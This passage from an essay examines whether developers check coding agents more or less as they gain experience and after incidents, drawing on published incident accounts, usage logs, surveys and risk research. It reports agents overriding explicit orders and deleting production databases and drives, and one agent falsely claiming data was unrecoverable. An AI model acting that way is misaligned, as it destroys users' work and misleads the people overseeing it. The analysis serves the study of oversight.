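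| Craig | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Tolochko | Had backups | The model and Google | Turned against Antigravity, not against other agents |

None of them reports abandoning coding agents. Crane comes closest to unchanged delegation, but only because he didn't say whether he had changed anything. A participant in a Cursor forum thread, *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, showed a similar attitude. This participant, who may not be the person who lost the data, asked how to keep the "Run Everything" setting and add a list of forbidden commands. They called the alternative, a list of allowed commands, "terrible" because almost everything needed manual confirmation.

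Lemkin and Grigorev both kept particular things back from agents rather than using agents less. In Lee and See's terms, their trust became more specific, which is consistent with better calibration. But the new limits follow the last accident quite closely. Grigorev took back control of the program that had deleted his database, but still accepted that an agent could reach production by other routes. Such limits prevent the same accident from happening again but may do little to prevent a different one. Crane's loss involved a token that no one had thought of as dangerous, so a rule about a particular infrastructure program wouldn't have helped him.

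They might have learned more from the fact that, in four of the accounts, the developer had already given the agent instructions meant to prevent damage. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, Grigorev had told the agent not to touch production, Crane had written safety rules, and Craig had said to leave the originals alone. The instructions failed for different reasons. Lemkin's agent ignored a clear order, Grigorev later agreed to the command that did the damage, Crane's agent guessed about what it was deleting, and Craig's misread the folders. Better wording would not have fixed any of these. Grigorev drew this conclusion most clearly when he told Rootly that an agent blocked from one command will find another way to do the same thing, so the real protection is to deny it access to production.

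Each developer's response matched where he placed the blame. Grigorev blamed his own process and rebuilt it. Crane blamed his suppliers and demanded that they add confirmations and tokens with limited powers. Tolochko blamed the product and asked for his money back. Lemkin blamed both himself and Replit, changed his own habits, and welcomed Replit's changes. Crane blamed everyone except himself but was just as committed to agents as Grigorev, so developers who blame the agent don't always stop delegating. Those who blame themselves may still be more likely to continue, since they have less reason to think worse of the agent, but a handful of cases can't establish this.

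The blame is also somewhat arbitrary, because most of these accidents needed several failures at once. PocketOS lost its database because the agent guessed, the token had unlimited powers, Railway asked for no confirmation and the backups were stored with the data. If any one of the first three failures had been avoided, the database would probably have survived. People who name one cause are choosing among several, and some have an interest in the choice. Crane had contacted lawyers and Tolochko wanted a refund, so dwelling on his own part wouldn't have helped either of them. That doesn't make their complaints wrong, but their public statements are an imperfect guide to how much they privately blamed the agent.

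### What an agent's "confession" is worth

Crane's post became famous partly because of what the agent wrote when he asked it to explain itself. It quoted its rules, said it had guessed instead of checking, and concluded that it had violated every one of those rules. Crane presented this as "the agent on the record, in writing". Other users also quote their agents' admissions. Saw_Moe, in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, introduces the agent's apology with "Here is what it admitted", and *CRITICAL BUG: Antigravity AI agent wiped my entire hard drive* quotes the agent calling itself "completely and absolutely stupid".

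These messages are poor evidence of why an agent acted. A language model writes them afterward from the text of the session and the user's question, with no separate record of what led to the earlier command. If the session contains a list of rules, a deletion and an angry demand for an explanation, the model is likely to write an apology that goes through the rules one by one, whether or not the rules played any part in what went wrong. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised taking some details of Crane's story "with a grain of salt" for this reason.

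When an agent confesses to damage, developers can check its claims about events by looking at the logs to see which commands ran and at the disk to see which files are missing. Lemkin's agent told him that the database couldn't be restored, which he learned was false when the rollback worked. It also told him that it had "panicked". Nobody can test that claim in the same way, and there's no reason to think it was more reliable.

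Text that the model wrote before the action is somewhat better evidence of why it acted than an apology written afterwards. In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything*, a user reread the reasoning the agent had displayed and found a remark that the build folder might not have been fully cleared, followed by a series of recursive deletions. The remark could have influenced those commands because it was part of the input from which the model produced them, though it may still leave out the most important reason for them.

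An agent's quick admission of a mistake is useful because it alerts the user to stop and look, as it did for Craig, but it's a bad reason to feel safer about the next session. We reasonably expect a colleague who gives a full and contrite account of a mistake to be more careful next time. An agent's apology doesn't change the model, and a new session starts without the lesson unless the user writes it into the project's instructions, where Crane's rules already were.

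### Who is missing

The people in these accounts chose to publish them. Lemkin and Grigorev each run a community with a large audience, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Developers have little reason to announce that they lost a week's work and went back to writing code by hand, or that they restored a backup and carried on as before.

Published accounts can overrepresent developers who kept using agents if those who quit are less likely to write about what happened. Suppose 100 developers lose a database, and half of them give up agents. If 2 of the 50 who quit and 10 of the 50 who carry on write about it, then 10 of the 12 published accounts (83%) will come from people who carried on. The absence of accounts from anyone who gave up agents altogether is therefore weak evidence that such people are rare.

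The accounts also lean towards cases where the data was recovered. All three databases were restored, each from a copy the developer hadn't known about or had believed was gone, but many of the losses in Zhong and colleagues' collection were permanent. People who never got their data back may well have been less forgiving than Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane.

Developers' statements about what they will do are even less direct evidence of what they actually do. Crane stated his intentions four days after the deletion, and Tolochko was writing in the middle of an argument. Grigorev announced a ban on Terraform commands, but nobody has published logs showing whether he kept to it. Only Lemkin, the one non-developer among them, left evidence of his behaviour over several months, in apps that anyone could visit.

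## How does delegation change as developers gain experience?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code logs and found that experienced users let the agent run without approval about twice as often as new users. They also interrupted it nearly twice as often.

These developers may have learned what the agent does well and begun to watch it instead of approving each step. They may also have stopped being careful. Or perhaps few individuals changed, and the people who disliked delegating stopped using the agent early, so only the keen ones used it long enough to count as experienced.

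### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

To compare users by experience, Anthropic counted the sessions run by each person who had signed up after 19 September 2025. It also measured turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

| Measure | Start | End |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (users with under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with 750 sessions) |
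| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |
| Length of the longest turns | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |

The last row compares dates rather than users. Only one turn in a thousand lasted that long, and the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

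Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. A user who reviews each action before it runs can refuse the bad ones and so rarely needs to interrupt. After turning off the approval prompts, the user can only step in by interrupting.

A rough calculation suggests that as developers gain experience, their added interruptions more than replace the refusals lost to auto-approval. In later data, Anthropic found that users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If a manually approved turn has three prompts, about 9% of such turns include a refusal. Moving another 20 sessions in every 100 to auto-approve would then remove about two refusals per 100 turns, while interruptions rose by four. The lost refusals would outnumber the added interruptions only if a typical turn had more than about seven prompts, which seems like a lot for a turn that lasts 45 seconds.

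More interruptions don't necessarily make delegation safer, though. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% the user supplied technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed the requirements (5%). Some of the corrections probably stopped a harmful action, but Anthropic doesn't list that among the common reasons. Developers also may not have time to interrupt an agent like Crane's, which deleted his database in nine seconds.

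Part of the change comes from the default setting. Claude Code at the time asked for approval unless the user told it not to, so even people who wanted fewer prompts started with manual approval. Anthropic acknowledges this, and adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It takes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that trust accumulates, but the average would rise just as gradually if developers each switched from manual approval to full auto-approval all at once, on different days.

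The users at 750 sessions are also unusual. Anthropic published the study 152 days after the sign-up cut-off, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Some probably ran several agents at once, which makes answering prompts impractical. Their 750th session also came late in the period, so they used newer versions of the model than many people had in their first sessions.

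### Settings that remove the prompts

According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command by June 2026. That figure includes anyone who did either just once, even in a throwaway project, so it is a poor guide to daily habits. The share of interactive sessions that start in bypass mode, 25%, is a better guide, although a few heavy users could account for many of those sessions.

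Among active users of the terminal version, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are broader than they look. A rule that allows every command starting with `python` lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. Anthropic considers such rules essentially the same as allowing everything.

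It reports rules of this kind for 43% and rules that openly allow any shell command for 5%, but doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with an allow rule. Nearly half of all users have in effect switched off their shell prompts if it means the former, and about a quarter if it means the latter.

Developers who write a rule like this to stop the agent from repeatedly asking about test runs may not realise how much they have allowed. Their reliance on the agent can then grow much faster than their trust in it.

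### What makes developers check more or less

Logs can't show why someone stopped checking. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a wider survey of 115 people, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About 61% of the survey respondents had used AI assistants for at least a year, and 43% had worked in IT for more than ten years. The researchers recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented.

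| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
| :--- | ---: |
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Checking harder when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges | 76.6% |
| Checking harder when a request is unexpected | 63.6% |
| Being more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Having become less careful over time | 33.6% |

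Respondents could choose several answers. The two figures of 33.6% come from separate items, and the 36 people behind each aren't necessarily the same.

Familiarity was the clearest reason interviewees checked agents less closely. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring"; the same person said there were too many to go through. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster. Deadlines also reduced scrutiny. A developer with three hours to deliver said he would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. Several interviewees also worried less when the agent was in a sandbox. One had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

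Respondents set firmer limits on some actions than on others. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to let an agent read than do other things, while 69.2% were less willing to let it delete files. Most would never give it sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator access (56.1%). Lee and See call this trust with high functional specificity. But developers' permission settings don't always match these limits. A developer who would refuse a request to read a password file may have a rule allowing Python commands that lets the agent read the same file without asking.

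Once an agent was running, 69.2% said they interrupted or redirected it when necessary, 52.3% checked the result at the end and 50.5% set limits beforehand. But 40.2% sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Most (70.1%) said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky. In Anthropic's data on its public API (the service through which other companies build on its models), humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic believes both figures are overestimates. Difficult tasks aren't always risky, but the contrast is a reason to treat these self-reports with caution.

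In the survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues suspect that respondents overstate their care, which would make the 33.6% who admit to being less careful an underestimate. With 107 respondents, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 25% to 43%.

A similar share, 31.8%, said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times. Gaining trust in an agent and becoming less careful with it could be the same change described in two ways, and the survey can't separate them. It also collected too little background information to compare junior developers with senior ones, or users of different agents.

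### The same developers six months later

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional software engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and matched 95 people across the two rounds. Most used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, not long-running agents, so the study is more relevant to checking code than to approving actions.

Participants rated on a five-point scale whether AI made them spend less or more time on each of six kinds of work. Vella and Blincoe averaged the ratings for reviewing, testing and debugging, then subtracted the average for designing, writing and refactoring. The difference grew from 0.26 to 0.53 points, a statistically significant shift towards checking, although neither average changed significantly by itself.

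This is evidence against a general loss of care, but individuals changed in both directions. For code review, 40% gave a higher rating in the second round and 23% gave a lower one. One engineer recalled being much more cautious six months earlier, "with a lot more fact checking". Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, maintainable and secure.

The study also gives some idea of how many people stop using AI assistants. Vella and Blincoe excluded four second-round respondents who didn't use them. Even if all four had used assistants in the first round, only about 4% of those who answered both times would have quit. But roughly 60 of the original 158 users never returned a usable second questionnaire. Those who did return one didn't differ significantly from the others in gender, experience, role, programming language, company size or country. Vella and Blincoe don't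 report whether the two groups differed in how much they liked the tools, which matters more here.

### Stated trust and career experience

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, daily users of AI trusted it more than weekly users did, but the most experienced developers were the most distrustful. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of the most experienced developers "highly" distrusted it.

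In a 2026 survey by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI's solutions above their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more, according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026).

By 2025, the gap between developers' use of AI tools and their trust in them had widened. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47.1% used them daily. But more respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%), and only 3% trusted it highly, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

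The 2026 survey, with 30,903 responses, shows more clearly when developers trust AI. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that 65.9% of those who answered the question on use used coding assistants or agents. Almost half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. These answers can't show whether trust has recovered since 2025, because trusting AI under a condition differs from trusting its accuracy in general. Our World in Data notes that the question about use also changed and that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to take part.

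TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive calling developers' scepticism "a critical safeguard" now that agents are more autonomous, but scepticism protects developers only if they act on it. @IT's *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) reports a Sonar survey of over 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking software, so it has an interest in making that gap look large.

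Developers with a long history in a project seem to check more. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) studied 9,427 pull requests (proposed code changes) made with agents up to August 2025. It defined core developers as the fifth who had written or reviewed the largest share of their project's pull requests. Core developers merged 11.2% of the agents' accepted changes without running any automated checks, compared with 19.1% for other developers.

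Some of that difference may come from the projects, since not all of them have automated checks. These checks test the code but not the agent's other actions.

### Earned trust, lost care or selection?

Anthropic's figures for its own staff are the best evidence that developers' trust in agents is earned. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It is reasonable for developers to intervene less if the agent needs less help. However, a model classified which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can complete a task and still cause damage along the way.

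A developer sees every day whether the agent finishes its tasks, but almost never sees serious damage. At the rate Tang and colleagues measured in session logs, about two thirds of developers would reach 750 sessions without any damage that was hard to reverse. Those developers could have good reason to trust the agent's code but very little reason to trust it with a database. If they relax their checks on both together, their experience doesn't justify all of the trust behind auto-approval.

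The strongest evidence that developers become less careful comes from their own reports and from an Anthropic experiment in which people caught fewer dangerous commands after seeing many permission prompts. But developers who approve these prompts with little scrutiny may still pay attention elsewhere. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans are easier to disagree with, though, and users may reject them for reasons unrelated to safety.

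Selection could produce the whole rise in auto-approval without anyone changing their habits. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new users auto-approve everything, the other 80 approve by hand, and nobody switches. If 40% of the first group and 15% of the second continue to 750 sessions, 8 auto-approvers and 12 others remain, so the auto-approval rate doubles to 40%. Auto-approvers need only be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, which is plausible when getting there means running five sessions a day.

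Selection can't be the whole explanation, because many people in the surveys and interviews describe a change in themselves. How much of the rise it accounts for is unknown. The following data would help to separate the three explanations:

| Data | If trust is earned | If care is lost | If selection explains the rise |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Early auto-approval among users who later reach 750 sessions | Near 20%, rising later | Near 20%, rising later | Already near 40% |
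| Each user's checks on risky actions over time | Hold steady while checks on routine actions fall | Fall along with checks on routine actions | Stay the same |
| Response to a less dependable model | Users check more | Users carry on as before | Individual habits stay the same, but more users leave |

Anthropic could fill in the first row now because it can link a Claude Code user's sessions. The second row is harder to fill in because someone has to decide which actions were risky. Anthropic could start by running the auto mode classifier over old sessions from users who have agreed to share their data.

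Sessions from before 14 August 2026 would be best to use, because auto mode began to become the default that day, and users who never change a default reveal little about their trust.

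## Do incidents make developers check more?

These habits come mostly from sessions that went well. We'd expect developers to check more after an agent destroys something, or after they hear that one has. Psychologists have found a similar effect in experiments, called algorithm aversion, in which people who see an algorithm make mistakes become less willing to use it, even if they'd make worse mistakes themselves.

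### Algorithm aversion

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The study had two stages:

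1. One group saw 15 of the model's predictions next to the true results. Another made 15 predictions and saw how they turned out, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage.
2. Everyone chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten new applicants. Each prediction that came close enough earned $1.

Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model, compared with $1.38 from their own predictions. But people who had seen the model's results were significantly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. The same happened when people ranked US states by airline passengers, though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both sets of predictions before choosing. Of these, 610 saw the model do better, yet the 741 were among the least likely to choose it.

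In the admissions study, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Seeing their own errors didn't significantly lower people's confidence in themselves.

If developers reacted like this, many would probably avoid agents after an incident, but the published accounts of lost databases and files show little sign of that. I think three differences explain much of the gap.

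First, the admissions model was off by about 23 percentiles on average, so participants repeatedly saw it miss. A developer may go years without seeing an agent do serious damage. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors.

Participants also had to use either the model's predictions or their own for all ten, whereas a developer can stop delegating one kind of action and leave the rest to the agent. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020), reports that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly.

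Finally, rejecting the model cost participants about 40 cents but didn't add any work, because they had to make the predictions anyway. By contrast, a developer who rejects the agent has to write the code.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people often prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human's. They acknowledge the evidence that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them err, but note that some of the other evidence for algorithm aversion comes from matters of taste, such as choosing books and jokes.

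### A survey of 203 developers

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. They listed seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets, changing production settings and running destructive commands, and asked how often respondents approved each without close review. Of the 201 who answered a question about security or privacy incidents or concerning practices involving agents, 147 (73%) knew of at least one.

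| Respondents | Often approved at least one type of action without close review |
| :--- | :--- |
| Everyone | 130 of 203 (64%) |
| Knew of an incident or concerning practice | 103 of 147 (70%) |
| Reported none | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| Carefully reviewed most or all generated code | 64 of 105 (61%) |
| Carefully reviewed less of it | 65 of 97 (67%) |

Developers who knew of an incident were about 1.6 times as likely as those who didn't to approve some actions without close review. Of those who knew of one, 103 did so and 44 did not, compared with 20 and 26 of the others. Wu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 3.02 (95% interval 1.46 to 6.38), or 2.76 (1.32 to 5.78) after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents and how they had been recruited.

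Being worried didn't make much difference either. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets (68%) and unsafe commands (62%). Developers who were more concerned were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from a prompt, but no more likely to use the safeguards the survey asked about.

#### Why the link isn't causal

These results don't show that hearing about incidents makes developers careless. Wu and colleagues questioned each person only once, so they can't tell whether the awareness or the approval habit came first. Developers who are enthusiastic about agents may also read more about them and approve more freely, without either causing the other.

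To see how strong that effect would have to be, suppose half of developers are enthusiasts, 95% of whom know of an incident and 85% of whom often approve without close review. In the other half, 50% know of an incident and 35% often approve without close review. Even if awareness had no effect within either half, 68% of aware developers would often approve without close review, compared with 40% of unaware developers, which is close to the real result. But the two halves would have to differ a great deal, in ways that the adjustment for length and frequency of use didn't capture.

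Another result suggests that something other than awareness is involved. The 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or disrupt operations, reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. Working on dangerous systems seems unlikely to make people careless. Perhaps these developers see more prompts, or perhaps some respondents tend to tick more boxes and give higher ratings. Wu and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation by excluding 12 people who gave the same answer for every action type, and the link between awareness and approval remained.

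Quick approval can also be sensible. A developer who has read about deleted databases might block the agent's access to production and then pay less attention to the remaining approval prompts. Wu and colleagues asked about restricted access but not about lists of pre-approved commands. They treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake.

The sample is another limitation, as only 46 people in it reported no incidents. The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions, after removing many completed suspiciously fast. When they analysed the two recruitment channels separately, the estimates for awareness were in the same direction, but some from the larger channel were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

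#### Hearing about damage and suffering it

The survey also measured awareness of incidents, which is very different from having lost a database. Respondents counted as aware if they had heard that agents sometimes write passwords into code, which is a security problem but doesn't delete anything. The survey didn't separate people whose own files an agent had destroyed from people who had only read about an incident.

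This survey is therefore evidence against the idea that publicity alone makes developers check much more. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed became more cautious after reading "horror stories", but the survey gives no sign that this reaction is common. We don't yet know how developers behave after suffering damage themselves. An agent's maker could best find out by using its logs to compare the same developers' permission settings before and after such damage.

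#### Careful with code, less so with actions

Careful code reviewers were only slightly less likely to let actions through (61% compared with 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the riskier action types without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

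Respondents also rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from close supervision (1) to independent work (5). For testing, 53% chose 4 or 5, compared with 39% for security and compliance and 34% for planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities for 2.1%.

The figures show that developers agree little on which activities agents should have less autonomy in. Individual developers may still treat activities differently. If one trusts an agent with tests but not planning, and another does the reverse, that difference falls into the remaining 70.3%, along with measurement error.

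Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy made up for it by approving actions more carefully or adding safeguards. More autonomy was associated with more approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested, and it was not significantly associated with safeguards in any of 110 tests.

### Rare harm and clean records

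The survey can't show why developers who know the risks don't check more. One possible reason is that people who learn about rare events from experience, rather than from stated odds, often act as if those events were less likely than they are.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed this with 100 students. Half read the odds of each gamble. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample outcomes by clicking them as often as they liked before choosing one for real money.

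One of the six problems resembles a developer's choice about checking. The students could accept a sure loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. Of the students who had read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who had only clicked the buttons. Each figure comes from 25 people, so both are rough, but rare events had less influence on the clicking group in all six problems.

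Across the six problems, the students who clicked took a median of 15 draws in total, or about seven per button. In a sample that small, a rare event usually turns up less often than its true rate or not at all. All 12 students who saw the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected. Recent draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

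For a developer, approving each command is the small certain loss, and letting the agent run unchecked is the gamble. Developers have far more than 15 sessions to learn from, but serious harm occurs in far fewer than one in ten of them.

#### What 750 sessions can show

Suppose an agent does serious harm once per 1,000 sessions, about twice the rate that Tang and colleagues found in session logs. If sessions are independent, an experienced developer who has run 750 sessions has a 47% chance (0.999^750) of having seen no serious harm. About 35% of such developers would have seen it once, and about 17% at least twice.

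If 750 sessions pass without an incident, the 3/n rule of thumb given earlier shows with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below about one in 250, which is four times the true rate in this example.

The risk also varies between developers, which makes records without serious harm more common. If half of developers faced no risk and the other half faced two serious harms per 1,000 sessions, the average would still be one per 1,000, but 61% of all developers would complete 750 sessions without any serious harm.

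#### How much one incident should change

An incident should make a developer more cautious, but a long clean record limits how much. Suppose a developer starts out thinking that serious harm happens either once in 200 sessions or once in 2,000, and that the two rates are equally likely. After 750 sessions without serious harm, the chance of the higher rate is about 3%. An incident then raises it to about 25%, because harm is ten times as likely under the higher rate. The developer should be much more worried than before but should still think the lower rate is more likely.

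That extra worry should also last around six months for a developer who runs 1,000 sessions a year, because it would take about 510 more clean sessions to bring the probability back down to 3%. If developers give recent sessions as much extra weight as the students gave recent draws, their caution will probably fade sooner. Developers have good reason to relax earlier if they have removed the access that caused the damage, but not if they have only had a few good weeks.

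#### Objections

One objection is that the students may have judged what they saw sensibly. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the result comes from sampling error, according to Barron and Ursino's *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013). People who draw a few samples tend to see too few rare events, so they can underestimate the odds without giving rare events too little weight. Barron and Ursino respond that the effect goes beyond sampling error.

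The dispute affects what would help developers. If they underestimate the risk only because they haven't seen enough harm, publishing the real rate of harm should correct their estimate. If they also give too little weight to risks they know about, publishing the rate may not change much, and limiting what the agent can access would be safer.

The experiment also differs from coding in important ways. Its rarest event had a probability of 2.5%, and the largest possible loss was 64 cents. Developers read about incidents, whereas the students who clicked had only their own samples. But a story about a deleted database doesn't include the odds of that happening, so it is a poor substitute for the descriptions the other students read.

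### Near misses

Developers could learn about risk much faster if they counted near misses as well as incidents. Suppose that for every action that does serious harm, nine equally dangerous ones do none, perhaps because the folder was empty or the terminal was logged in to a test account. If serious harm occurred once per 1,000 sessions, dangerous actions would occur ten times. Almost half of developers would get through 750 sessions without serious harm, but only about one in 1,900 would get through them without a dangerous action.

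But developers have to notice these actions and see them as warnings. An unchecked command that happens to do no damage may leave no visible sign, and only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited what their agents did.

Even a near miss that people know about can make them feel safer. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, define near misses as events in which chance helped avert a failure, and argue that managers fail to learn from them because they judge them as successes. In one of their experiments, everyone received the same data about failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, so a difference between the groups' decisions would come from that paragraph. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, research consistently finds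 that near misses reassure people more often than they alarm them.

Alexey Grigorev had a warning of this kind when his agent began creating far more cloud resources than he expected. He could have concluded that he didn't know which resources the infrastructure program had on record, and that the agent didn't have that information either. Instead, he went straight on to the clean-up that deleted his database. The warning is easier to see in hindsight.

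*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), a later study by the same researchers, found that near misses can lead to action as well as complacency. It looked at hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. Its abstract, quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), attributes the riskier decisions to people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur. People who see it as a disaster that almost happened may take more care. A developer whose agent deletes test data could likewise think "it only deleted test data" or "it would have deleted production if I'd been logged in."

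The near-miss research covers only good outcomes that depended on chance. When a developer presses Esc just in time, or a sandbox blocks a deletion, the good outcome is partly due to the safeguard, so feeling somewhat safer is reasonable. None of these experiments tested developers with coding agents, and programmers, who spend much of their day looking for bugs, may respond to near misses better than most people do.

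### Normalization of deviance

Developers may also get used to warnings they once took seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), her study of the 1986 Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster. The book describes how people at NASA came to accept repeated evidence of a fault.

The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was eroding them, which the design didn't allow for. Engineers studied the damage after each flight and tried to fix the cause, adding heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back, and that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. At each review, NASA compared the latest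 damage with what it had accepted the time before, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

The Challenger engineers had analysed the damage, and the later successful flights had convinced them that it was safe to continue. Vaughan rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", she writes in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

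Security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 essay on Embrace The Red. He argues that companies let unreliable model outputs trigger serious actions, usually without trouble, and then reduce human oversight because "it worked last time". Temporary shortcuts gradually become normal practice. He is most worried about attackers who hide instructions in text that an agent reads, because a company can go a long time without an attack and mistake that for good security.

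Willison (2025), a software engineer who writes about AI, endorsed the essay and later recognised the same risk in his own work. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (2026), he says that he no longer reviews every line agents write, even for production systems. He compares this to using another team's software at a large company, where he would read the documentation but look at the code only if something broke. He is still uncomfortable because an agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. Each time a model gets the code right without close monitoring, he sees a risk that he'll later trust it at the wrong moment.

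Willison has 25 years of engineering experience and knows the theory well, but he has still drifted away from reviewing code. He doesn't say that he has also stopped checking destructive commands.

Normalization of deviance is a poor fit for developers who work alone. Vaughan calls it an organisational phenomenon, and Astronomy reports that NASA followed every prescribed procedure before the launch. A developer working alone has no colleagues to reassure them and may have no procedure to follow. The closest parallel is probably a team that shares a list of allowed commands. Members add to the list whenever an approval prompt annoys them, and eventually new members take the whole list for granted.

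The normalization theory is also hard to test. Willison has predicted a "Challenger disaster of AI" for three years running, according to *AI state of the union*, a set of notes on one of his podcast interviews. If a year without a disaster counts as further normalization and a disaster counts as proof, no outcome would count against the theory. The *Challenger* example makes this worse, because organisations that relaxed a rule and came to no harm rarely become case studies.

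The most important objection is that relaxing a check can be the right response to evidence. The shuttle's seals kept eroding, so NASA was accepting a known fault. Agents, however, have improved at many tasks, and a developer who checks those tasks less may just be responding to that improvement. Willison's own example is asking for simple code that runs a database query and returns the results. He has seen Claude Code do this correctly many times, so he has good reason to read that code less closely, but not to let the agent delete databases unchecked.

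## How does confidence in one's own skill affect delegation?

Many skilled developers are as confident about supervising an agent as they are about writing code, so they poorly fit a prediction from research on factory automation. That research predicts, roughly, that people who can do the work themselves, as Willison could with that database query, will hand over less of it.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

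In a 1994 paper, John Lee and Neville Moray reported on experiments with operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators tended to leave a controller on automatic when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and to take over by hand when their self-confidence was greater. Someone with little trust in a controller might therefore still use it if they expected to do worse by hand.

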